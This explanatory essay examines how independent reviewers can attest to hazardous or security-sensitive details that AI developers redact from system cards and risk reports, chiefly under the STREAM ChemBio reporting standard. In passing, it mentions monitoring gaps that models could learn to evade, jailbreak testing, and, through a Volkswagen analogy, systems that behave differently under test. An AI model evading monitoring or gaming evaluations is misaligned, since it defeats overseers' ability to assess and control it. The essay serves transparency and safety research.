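# Third-party attestation for details withheld from AI safety reports on security grounds

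## What safety reports withhold and what an outside attestation is

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and publish their findings, but keep some details private. A question that measures whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen may reveal a little about how to grow it, and a list of gaps in a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it. Readers of the public version have to trust the company on any claim that depends on the missing parts. Third-party attestation is one proposed remedy. The company shows the missing parts to an outside party, which then states publicly what it saw and what it concluded.

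Developers usually publish these accounts in a model report, a public document on a model's testing and risks, also called a system card or model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and the model's honesty, among other topics. In a risk report, the developer argues from evidence that the risk from its models is at a stated level. According to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic organized its August 2026 risk report by type of risk, threat model (an account of who or what might cause the harm, and how) and AI model, with current capabilities, safeguards and an overall level of risk.

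In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned model behaviour from "very low" to "low". It referred readers to the August risk report for the discussion, linking to a file whose name begins with "Redacted".

### From a test score to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, includes sample passages for imaginary model reports. Together, the passages let a reader follow one claim from start to finish.

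The imaginary developer worries about people trying to make a dangerous pathogen with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree. It assumes that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is a major barrier for many of them, so it would be concerned if a model gave accessible, PhD-level advice on technique. It therefore tests the model with multiple-choice questions on laboratory troubleshooting, on which human novices score 60%. Before the test, the developer registers how it will interpret the score. A score below 60% will be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, while 60% or more will be minor evidence that the model has it and will require further tests.

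Suppose the model answers 25 of 48 questions correctly, or 52%. The developer concludes that the model does not offer expert-level help and releases it without special biological safeguards. That looks like a sound chain, but a reader who cannot see one of the links has trouble with everything after it:

- If the developer hides the questions, nobody outside can tell how far they bear on weapons work. In the specimen, about 30% of them concern techniques that most misuse would probably not involve, and readers know this only because the developer admits it.
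- If the developer hides the number of questions, the 52% is hard to interpret. With 48 questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 66%, on both sides of the 60% line. With 1,000 questions it would run from about 49% to 55%.
- Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Without those details, 52% could be the model's ceiling or the result of a lazy prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of government evaluators, contains a warning that weak elicitation can lead testers to misjudge a model significantly. A model that still refuses dangerous-sounding questions would also score low, for a reason that disappears once somebody gets around the refusals.
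- If the developer does not say when it chose the 60% line, a sceptic can suspect that it drew the line after seeing the score.

Release decisions can rest on uncertain judgements about what a model can do. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model gave meaningful help towards biological weapons, and it released the model under a stricter tier of safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It released Fable 5.1, the general-access version, with the biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5.

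Withholding test details does the most harm when the developer's conclusion is reassuring. If a developer reports that Opus 4 might be dangerous, readers lose little by not seeing the test questions. But the case for releasing the model then rests on its safeguards, and developers have good reasons not to disclose how those work.

### What developers leave out, and why

Developers and evaluators withhold at least the following:

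- Hazardous test questions and answers. In a specimen by McCaslin and colleagues, the pathogen, the gene cluster and four protocol steps of about 600 words are missing. The reader can still see how the question works and learns that it sits at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty.
- Methods of getting past safeguards. The same government evaluators, in AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, compare full publication of jailbreak tests (attempts to make a model answer what it should refuse) to giving the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook".
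- Elicitation details. A recipe for getting more out of a model is useful to attackers, and to competitors as well.
- Security measures. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic conceded that its monitoring did not reach all agentic use (work that a model carries out with tools over many steps) and that there were simple ways to disable it. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version.
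- Training details. In its September system card Anthropic gives the broad categories of its training data and calls the whole "a proprietary mix".
- Threat models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers already withhold details of how they think a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack might go.

Most items on that list are withheld because someone could misuse them. Researchers use the term information hazard for the risk that publishing true information helps someone cause harm. A security-constrained omission is a detail that a developer leaves out of a public report, saying that publishing it would create a security risk. The definition relies on the developer's stated reason because outsiders cannot inspect the detail and judge for themselves.

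A second reason is to protect the test. Once questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly reflect memory. The members of the AAIMES Network think that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce this risk much. This reason applies even when the questions are harmless, as in an algebra exam. Both reasons partly apply to Anthropic's monitoring weaknesses. The blog commentary reports that the company wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data, presumably because a later model could learn from them how to avoid being monitored.

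Commercial secrecy is another reason for redaction. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal business secrets without enough public benefit to outweigh the loss. It used almost the same wording in its February 2026 report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Read literally, this wording requires Anthropic to weigh public benefit only when it redacts business secrets, so it could redact a passage for misuse risk even if the passage mattered a great deal to the report's argument.

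Law can also forbid publication, for instance where a test draws on classified material. Anthropic did not list this among its grounds.

A redaction is an omission that the developer marks in the text. The mark helps readers a good deal because it shows them that something is missing and where. The table of contents in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The entry doesn't give the appendix's subject, but a critic can at least ask about it.

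Readers cannot ask about a silent omission because nothing in the public text reveals it. The blog commentary on the August report praises Anthropic's candour about its monitoring gaps "provided they aren't covering anything else up", but a reader of the public text cannot check whether that is true. Many silent omissions probably have nothing to do with security. McCaslin and colleagues complain that model reports frequently lack basic methodological details, and they point to the commercial schedules under which companies write them. An outside reader cannot tell whether a detail was left out in haste or deliberately concealed.

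Developers can also replace the sensitive text with a summary. The AAIMES Network recommends this for dangerous datasets, saying that evaluators should explain how they built and validated the questions and perhaps supply synthetic examples. A good summary may give readers most of what they need, but they have only the developer's account and cannot see what it leaves out.

Removing some details, such as a pathogen's name in a sample question, usually does not weaken a safety report's conclusion. A redaction is material if the removed text bears on whether the conclusion is right. For example, a developer might remove an account of how to switch off monitoring when the conclusion depends on that monitoring. Readers often cannot tell whether a redaction is material, but someone who has read the removed text can.

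### What an attestation is

"Attestation" has a settled meaning in product certification. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for that field's vocabulary, it means issuing a statement, after a review and a decision, "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". The statement does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. It is called a declaration if the maker of the product issues it and a certification if an independent outsider does. The standard defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and it counts a consultant who acts for the maker and under its control as the maker, whatever company the consultant belongs to. A reviewer's contract with an AI developer therefore affects whether the reviewer's statement counts as third-party.

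The term is looser for AI safety reports. An attestation here is a public statement by an independent reviewer about withheld material that it has examined. The reviewer may say that it disagrees with the developer, whereas an ISO attestation is always a finding that the product passed. The larger difference is that an ISO attestation is made against "specified requirements", such as a written standard for a toaster's insulation. There is often no agreed requirement for a blacked-out paragraph in a risk report, so the reviewer has to spell out what it is vouching for.

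Attestation is easily confused with auditing, evaluation and endorsement. An audit, in the ISO sense, is a process in which the auditor gathers information and judges how far something meets requirements fixed in advance. An attestation may come at the end of an audit, or after a short review of a few redacted pages. Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI developers to go much further than such a review, covering company-wide practices with deep access to non-public information. An evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or the organisation behind it, but a reviewer can attest to withheld text without running the model. An endorsement is a recommendation. Someone might attest that every redaction in a report is proper and still think that the company should not have released the model.

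A developer's account of what an outsider found does not count as attestation either, because an attestation has to come from the outsider. For example, Anthropic writes in its September system card that external testing by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

### Four things a reviewer can certify

Suppose the imaginary developer with 48 questions publishes its score of 52% but redacts the questions and the elicitation methods. A reviewer could certify any of four things, illustrated by the invented statements below.

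1. That the developer shared the details: "In March the developer gave us all 48 questions, the answer key and its notes on prompting, none of which appear in the public report."
2. That the redactions are justified: "We read the eleven redacted passages. Each contains information that would help someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen, and we could not find a safe way to rewrite them."
3. That the hidden evidence is as described: "The report describes the questions as laboratory troubleshooting and gives a score of 52%. We read every question and re-marked the answers. Both statements are accurate."
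4. That the conclusion follows: "Having seen the withheld material, we agree that these results support the developer's judgement that the model does not offer expert-level laboratory help."

A reviewer could sign the first without reading the file, because it confirms little more than receipt. The second requires a reviewer who knows biosecurity, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe, since a developer can have excellent reasons for hiding a bad test. The reviewer needs raw records for the third. Only the fourth addresses the claim that most readers care about. It is also the hardest to support, because the conclusion may depend on information outside the redacted passages. For example, if a test used 48 badly chosen questions and the report described them accurately, the report would pass the third check but should fail the fourth.

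A line such as "an independent expert has reviewed the redacted material" could mean any of these, and a hurried reader will tend to assume the fourth. Some reviews combine them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, addresses Anthropic's argument and includes a passage on the company's redaction decisions.

Two practices affect how far readers can rely on an outside attestation. Reviewers seldom see everything, so some use an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions the review depends on that they ask the developer to confirm. One might be that the tested model is the same as the released one. A wrong answer can invalidate the review even if the reviewer made no mistakes. Developers may also insist on publication review, the right to read the reviewer's text before release and ask for confidential details to be removed. They probably wouldn't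 share dangerous material without some right of this kind, but it also gives them a chance to soften criticism.

There are four main views on what should happen to withheld details. One, reflected in the STREAM standard, is that an omission backed by an attestation should count as disclosure. A stricter view is that only evidence the public can check should earn credit. Others would send the details to governments and vetted recipients, an approach that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has set out in disclosure tiers. Still others hope that cryptographic and hardware proofs can replace trusted reviewers. Which view is most persuasive depends largely on how much reviewers can see, whether they are free to report what they find, and whether the developers' reasons for withholding are sound.

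## The view that an attested omission should count as disclosure

STREAM, the reporting standard that supplied the 48-question example, has an explicit rule for attested omissions. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025, after taking comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological ("ChemBio") capabilities, in which a model is scored on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Developers can use it as a checklist for writing model reports, and outsiders can use it to grade them.

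The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat behind a test, its design and grading, the elicitation, the model's scores, the comparison baseline and the developer's conclusions. Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list of details for full credit. A grader awards 1 point if a report contains the minimum and all or most of the longer list, 0.5 if it contains the minimum but too little of the rest, and 0 otherwise.

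These points measure how well a developer reports its tests, not whether the model is safe or even whether the tests are any good. A developer could earn full marks for reporting a badly designed test, as long as readers could see from the report that the design was bad.

### The rule and the reasons for it

Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for leaving out sensitive information if it confirms in the model report that it shared that specific information with an independent party, and if that party then provides a relevant attestation. McCaslin and colleagues give a government AI safety or security institute as an example of a suitable party.

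Their main reason is that a transparency standard shouldn't push companies into publishing dangerous material. Their examples are detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens where the facts are not widely known. They asked biosecurity experts, outside evaluators and company staff which draft criteria might call for such material, then rewrote or dropped the flagged criteria and left the attestation rule to cover the remaining cases.

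McCaslin and colleagues also wanted a standard that companies could meet. They hold that a report gives outsiders enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all the criteria. Suppose a developer has one prompt that it ought to keep secret, and it can't fully meet the criterion on elicitation without disclosing that prompt. With no exemption, the developer could never pass, however carefully it reported everything else, and it would have less reason to try. The rule lets it meet the criterion by showing the prompt to a third party who can attest to it.

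"Sensitive" is a wider category here than "hazardous". McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard should not ask for anything that developers believe could pose a meaningful national security risk, reveal proprietary methods or otherwise be inappropriate to publish. A company could therefore seek the same credit for an attested trade secret as for an attested pathogen protocol. The wording also makes the developer's belief the test of sensitivity. The outside party doesn't have to say whether it agrees, so a company can get credit even if no one independent has agreed that the secrecy was necessary.

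### How the requirement varies

The general rule is one of several provisions in STREAM that let a developer withhold something, and McCaslin and colleagues ask for different things in return depending on the provision.

| Withheld material | What the developer must provide instead |
|---|---|
| Sensitive information in general | Confirmation that it shared the specific information, plus a relevant attestation from the recipient |
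| Methods that could help attackers get past safeguards | Sharing with at least one third party |
| Sensitive elicitation details without which it cannot fully show rigour | A third-party attestation of rigour, in the model report |
| Major parts of an example question | Enough remaining text to show how complex the task is |
| Sensitive parts of an automated grader's prompt | Nothing further |
| Sensitive details of disagreements about the results | Nothing further about those details |

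Much of this variation makes sense. Readers can still learn a lot from a partly redacted question, so an outside party would add little. But if a developer describes its elicitation only as "custom fine-tuning", readers have almost nothing to judge, and they need someone who has seen the data and methods to tell them whether the effort was serious. For elicitation, McCaslin and colleagues ask for an attestation and specify what it should cover.

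The treatment of safeguards is harder to understand. The quality of the attempts to get past a model's refusals can determine what its score means, yet the instruction on this point mentions only sharing, not a public statement. A developer could send its list of jailbreaks to a government institute, hear nothing back and claim the exemption, though the institute might privately think the jailbreaks were weak. The general rule may still apply as well, and the institute would then have to say something, but McCaslin and colleagues don't settle this.

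The other details that the criterion covers do give readers some protection. In the specimen text, the imaginary developer reports 47 jailbreaking techniques, 39 ways around content filters and 3 ways of retrieving knowledge that training was supposed to remove. Its internal team spent 240 person-hours on them over six weeks. The public learns how much work was done without seeing the methods. An outsider could use those figures as a decent starting point for questions, although 47 weak techniques may be less useful than one good one.

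STREAM specifies very little about what an attestation must contain. Its scoring rules, detailed checklist for graders and reporting template for developers don't mention attestations, so a grader has no minimum wording to look for and no list of things the outside party should have checked. STREAM asks for independence but doesn't define it, which leaves open whether a paid contractor qualifies. It doesn't require particular expertise either. Apart from the request for "rigour" in elicitation, a statement only has to be relevant to the missing information, so a bare confirmation of receipt could arguably pass.

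### When hidden tests support the conclusion

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate every criterion with an example of good reporting. In the one for explaining a risk conclusion, an imaginary developer rates its model "Medium Risk" and ranks its evidence. The primary evidence is a study of how much the model helped novices. The developer calls red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, "important", one question-and-answer test "supporting" and another "minor".

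The developer then says it assessed 12 threat scenarios internally but can't report them in detail because of information hazards. It calls this unreported testing "important" too, and says the results confirmed that the model did not need a higher risk designation. The developer thus ranks these hidden tests above two tests whose results readers can see.

The hidden tests also affect the developer's rule for raising the risk level. The specimen lists five conditions, such as scoring above human experts on two or more benchmarks, and at least three must hold before the developer moves the model up a tier. Another of the five is a major increase in threat in four or more of the internally tested scenarios. If exactly two of the other conditions held, the hidden tests would determine whether the model moved up.

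In the example passage, six US government biosecurity experts reviewed the methodology in detail and, according to the developer, independently agreed with the risk category after considering the published and internal results. This is not an attestation, because the experts make no statement of their own. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the passage to illustrate a different criterion, so it would be unfair to treat it as their idea of a proper attestation. Still, it is a little worrying that a model of good reporting leaves readers to rely on the developer's account of what the experts concluded from hidden evidence.

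The developer also seems to undervalue the experts' review for readers who haven't seen the internal tests. These readers have no other independent reason to believe what the developer reports about the 12 scenarios, so the review should matter a great deal to them. The developer calls it "minor evidence", which may be right for staff who have seen the tests.

### What the exemption does to a score

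A hypothetical report covers one test, to which 20 of the criteria apply. The developer fully meets 9, partly meets 4 and fails 7. Its score is 9 + (4 × 0.5) = 11 points out of 20, or 55%.

Suppose three of the seven failures occurred because the developer, citing security, withheld its example question, its elicitation methods and its account of how testers bypassed the safeguards. If an independent party supplies satisfactory attestations for all three, the developer's score rises by 3 points to 14 out of 20, or 70%.

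It still has not met the standard. The other four failures might be omissions such as a missing confidence interval or description of the graders, which would not help an attacker. Fixing those would add 20 percentage points, and completing the four partly met criteria would add another 10. In this example, the developer could gain twice as much from ordinary disclosure as from attestation.

The 15-point rise also depends on the withheld details being the only ones missing. Each criterion has several elements, and a report must contain all the minimum ones to earn even half a point. For elicitation, these include how testers prompted the model and whether they gave it tools such as web search. If the developer withheld its prompts for security reasons but forgot to mention tools, the report would still score zero on that criterion, even with an attestation about the prompts.

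The 70% figure does not show how the developer reached it. Another developer could reach the same figure by publishing everything the first one withheld, and a reader comparing the two totals could not tell which developer had withheld details.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped to write, to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of that spring.

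For most of the benchmarks, two of the three graders applied the criteria separately, noting which passages in the report supported each judgement. All three then met to resolve disagreements, and took a majority vote in the few cases where they couldn't agree. Only one grader made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The graders sent summaries to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections before settling the final grades. They left out red-teaming and studies of human volunteers, which STREAM does not yet cover.

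Under the attestation rule, they also counted an element as met if third-party attestations were provided and the developer said it had omitted a detail to avoid revealing sensitive information.

At least one of the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part for at least one test, and met 8 of those 16 in full. The total is probably 23 because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, and merging them leaves 23. For example, a test has either human or automated grading, and either a human baseline or some other comparison.

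Those figures combine the best reporting from every company, and no single test came close to them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biological risk questions. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a much coarser comparison from July 2025 in the non-profit's survey of AI companies, is more positive. It credits Anthropic with a "high level of detail" on Claude Opus 4 and more than ten reported evaluations, although a report can list many tests and still leave out a good deal about each one.

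None of the three reports even partly met any of the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues note in particular that the reports lack example questions, full elicitation details, and any concrete account of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Developers might well cite security as a reason to withhold the example questions and the elicitation details, so attestations should help most there. But no report earned even half a point on either, so no attestation can have earned credit for them. The paper shows that Reed and colleagues were willing to give credit for attestations, but its text doesn't describe any case in which one changed a grade. They give the reasons for individual grades in an accompanying spreadsheet.

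That isn't strong evidence against the rule, because all three reports came out before STREAM did and the companies couldn't have written them with its exemption in mind. It does show how many omissions have nothing to do with security:

- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published work, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.
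- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test. It had used a version in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, the organisation that designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every right answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't have ignored it, but the apparent lack of progress may have come from the easier format.
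- Anthropic used a private 33-question test on biological weapons and published no sample question. Readers couldn't tell whether it required recalling facts or planning a procedure.

Only the Anthropic example raises an obvious security problem, and Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed. They point out that OpenAI did this in 2024, and that a single question is much less likely than a whole test to contaminate future training data.

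For elicitation, they recommend that a developer publish as much as it can and give the full details to an independent third party, which can then verify that the elicitation followed best practices and "attest to this publicly". This requires more of the third party than STREAM's general wording does, because it must check the work before making a statement. The recommendation also covers details that a developer withholds for commercial reasons.

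The comparison is more than a year old in a field that moves quickly, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already becoming more detailed. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

### Outside involvement in later reports

Companies have since continued to involve outsiders in their testing. In its November 2025 comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on long virology tasks developed with SecureBio. Anthropic had also used red-teamers from the consulting firm Deloitte for Opus 4.

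An organisation that writes the questions, or spends weeks attacking the model, may know a great deal that the public doesn't, which would make it a good candidate to issue an attestation. But the developer gets no exemption under STREAM for that involvement until the organisation makes a statement about the withheld details. A developer can truthfully list several respected partners in a report even if none of them has vouched for anything in it.

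Anthropic's September 2026 system card has the same gap. Its line about METR's testing doesn't identify any withheld detail that METR examined, so it would not satisfy the attestation rule even if the rule covered that part of the card.

METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated AI research comes closer, since METR wrote it and discusses the redactions. STREAM would still give Anthropic no points for it, because the first version of the standard covers only ChemBio benchmarks and graders count only what appears in the model report itself. They ignore even a human baseline available in a benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues want everything in one place so that readers don't have to hunt for it. Applying this rule strictly to attestations, though, would penalise reviewers for publishing on their own websites, where the developer has less control over the text. A developer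 could solve the problem by reprinting the statement in full, and a revised standard could accept a prominent link.

McCaslin and colleagues mention government institutes most often as recipients. According to Reed and colleagues, several developers were already sharing many evaluation details with such institutes by October 2025. They cite a December 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as an example. The public can learn from such a report what a government's own tests found, but the report attests to OpenAI's tests only if the institute also says which of OpenAI's private details it saw and how it assessed them.

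An institute that already publishes evaluation reports should not find it difficult to add this. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to state an evaluation's purpose and the uses it is meant to inform, and to document their metrics, datasets and protocols. An institute could describe its review of a developer's withheld material in the same way, perhaps in a few paragraphs. Getting the developer's permission to publish that description may be harder.

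### Thin statements and full credit

The most serious objection to the rule is that a developer can earn the same point for a thin attestation as for a thorough one. One reviewer might write, "The developer has shared its elicitation methods with us." Another might spend three weeks running the test with its own prompts, find that the score rises only from 52% to 54%, and publish the comparison. Both statements are relevant to the withheld information. The first shouldn't pass as an attestation of elicitation rigour, but a grader would have no clear ground for rejecting a similar statement about other sensitive details.

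Attesting that a reviewer received the withheld details can be very different from attesting that the tests were adequate. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a set of cyberattack tests on which Meta's model scored 5%. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score rose to 100%. A reviewer who had only received Meta's original settings could have truthfully said so and still missed the problem. As Stein-Perlman points out, the model turned out not to have dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's tests had not ruled them out, contrary to its claim.

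Smaller choices matter too. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, allowing the model a single attempt. When it recalculated to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. An attester could easily have confirmed that the original calculation was accurate, but that would not have helped readers judge whether one attempt was a sensible limit.

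The rule also creates a poor incentive. A thorough review takes weeks of expert time and may end in public criticism, while a letter confirming receipt takes an afternoon. If both earn 1 point, a company that cares mainly about its score will prefer the letter. McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to resist superficial compliance, so this looks like a gap in the design.

The best defence of this view is probably that publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. A developer gets full credit for publishing its elicitation methods even if no competent person ever reads them. STREAM rewards developers for making a check possible, and giving the material to an independent institute also does that. On this view, a thin attestation letter deserves its point because it establishes that somebody outside the company has the information. The letter also has some deterrent value, since a developer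 that claims to have tried 47 jailbreaks will be more careful about the claim if a government holds the list.

This defence is partly right, but it leaves out who can check the methods. Anyone can check published methods, including hostile critics and people who become interested two years later, while only parties chosen by the developer can check withheld ones. If a chosen reviewer only acknowledges receipt, no outsider can do the checking instead. An attestation should therefore earn the same credit as publication only if the reviewer has done at least some of the checking that publication would have allowed others to do.

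McCaslin and colleagues could also say that grading the quality of attestations would make the scores more subjective. They wanted different graders to reach similar results, and had five people score two model reports with a late draft to see whether they did. Asking graders to decide whether a statement is "thorough" would certainly cause arguments. But they solved the same problem elsewhere by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. They don't ask graders whether an answer key is good, for instance. They ask whether the developer has reported any quality checks on it. Graders could ask similar questions about an attestation:

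- Does the reviewer say exactly which withheld items it saw, and whether it saw all of them?
- Did it repeat any of the tests or re-mark any of the answers?
- Does it say whether the withheld material supports the developer's conclusion?
- Does it disclose who paid for the review and whether the developer could ask for changes to the text?

METR's four tests for redactions could supply further questions. None of these questions requires much judgement from a grader, but a reviewer must be willing to answer them in public.

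The scoring could also give half a point for a confirmation of receipt and reserve the full point for a statement that reports a check and its result. The hypothetical developer with three withheld items would then score 62.5% (12.5 out of 20) with three confirmations of receipt, and 70% with three reported checks. Public scorecards could separate the two sources of credit, showing "55% published, 15% attested" instead of a single total. Neither change would require a developer to publish anything dangerous.

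McCaslin and colleagues call the first version of STREAM a starting point and expect to revise it, but it was still the latest version when Reed and colleagues applied it in October 2025. In that version, the exemption is a reasonable way to avoid punishing developers for keeping dangerous details private, but it is a poor guide to how much an attestation is worth. Readers have to judge that from the attestation's wording.

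## The view that only publicly checkable evidence should earn credit

A stricter scorecard would give no credit for withheld details, whatever reviewers wrote about them. The hypothetical developer with three attested omissions would then stay at 55% instead of rising to the 70% that STREAM allows. The score would measure how much the public can check, which need not imply that the developer was wrong to withhold the rest.

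### Why a reviewer's word might earn nothing

Scientists publish their methods so that other people can find the mistakes. Journals print the methods even though referees have already reviewed the paper, because referees miss things and some of the best criticism comes from rivals who would be glad to see the result fail. An attestation gives readers only the equivalent of the referee's verdict. They know that somebody competent was satisfied, but they can't examine or criticize the withheld details themselves.

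AI test results would benefit from scrutiny by more people. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores diverged beyond a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up can produce such gaps without any error, but someone who sees only one score won't learn of any discrepancy. A reviewer who reads a developer's private file will often see only one score.

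The developer also picks the reviewer, and can pick a lenient one. Suppose a chosen reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw in a hidden test. If the developer published the test instead, a typical outside reader might have only a 5% chance, but the chance that at least one of 30 such readers working independently would spot the flaw is 79%. With five readers it is 23%, so the argument depends on enough people looking. Outsiders sometimes do look. People whom Google DeepMind did not choose compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of human experts, which they could do only because the scores were public.

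Publication also helps outsiders notice when a developer changes its policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. They point out that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft policy before publishing the final version. Its Grok 4 model scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Anyone could compare the two public versions, whereas a reviewer bound by confidentiality might have spotted the change and been unable to mention it.

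The last argument is that if a developer earns as much credit for an attested omission as for publication, it has a reason to withhold anything that would be awkward to publish, such as a weak attempt at elicitation. Disclosure already seems to be declining. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall probably reflects a harder test, since the researchers raised the bar for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. A company might have a commercial reason to hide a model's electricity consumption, but a security reason is harder to think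 of.

### Volkswagen and the road tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars show what testers can find when the company being tested hasn't chosen them. The cars had software that recognised an official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on while it lasted, so they passed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary American roads. The engineers published their results in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly complied.

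An expert whom Volkswagen had invited to check its laboratory results would have found them accurate. The expert could honestly have attested that the evidence was as described, but the public would have learned nothing about the cars' emissions on the road. The engineers learned more because they tested the cars in conditions that Volkswagen had not set, which they could do without its permission or source code.

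Testers Volkswagen had not chosen found the discrepancy in road tests, but it took officials with legal powers to get the company to explain it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had investigated and threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

AI models are harder to check in this way. Anyone could drive a Volkswagen, but the public version of a model usually refuses dangerous requests, so outsiders can't easily measure what it could do without its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that they give some outside evaluators "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse. Publishing exhaust readings doesn't help anyone to pollute, but giving everybody a helpful-only model would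 be reckless.

Models with openly released weights come closest to the Volkswagen case, since outsiders can download them and run any test they like. But their developers don't necessarily publish much else. Wan and colleagues give DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, an average of only 30 out of 100.

### Withheld information in three scorecards

Public scorecards come close to following the strict rule, but their organisers' reasons are mostly practical, and all the scorecards leave some room for outside reviews.

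The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven experts read a file of evidence and grade the companies in six areas, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The file contains public documents, press reports, outside assessments and answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

Survey answers can therefore raise a grade, but the Future of Life Institute publishes them in full. It describes the two appendices of its report as the complete evidence base, which excludes documents that only the panel sees. But publishing an answer doesn't make it checkable. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company can get credit for a public statement that nobody outside the company has tested.

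Outside reviews can also raise a grade. One indicator covers whether a company commissions independent experts to verify its dangerous-capability evaluations and judge their quality. The institute considers how much of the data and logs the experts could see and whether their findings are "published unredacted". It says such scrutiny is especially needed in fields like biosecurity, where companies may cite information hazards to limit transparency. The institute is therefore closer to the supporters of attestation than to the strict view.

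All nine companies are marked "Not Mentioned" for this indicator. In risk assessment, the area that includes it, no company scored above a C+. The grading scale associates an A with independent review, a B with limited external review and a C with "little external input". Better outside reviews might well have raised the leading companies' grades, though panel members were free to give the indicator little weight.

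However, the institute doesn't take points off for details that almost every company withholds. For example, it doesn't grade investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

Wan and colleagues' index scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, most of which concern whether the developer discloses a particular fact. For one of them, a developer can earn a point by disclosing the security measures it uses to prevent theft or unauthorised release of its model weights. As these indicators are worded, showing a fact to the researchers in confidence would not earn the point.

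But companies can earn points by making private information public during scoring. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit transparency reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This new information accounted for roughly half the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which came last with 14 points each. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

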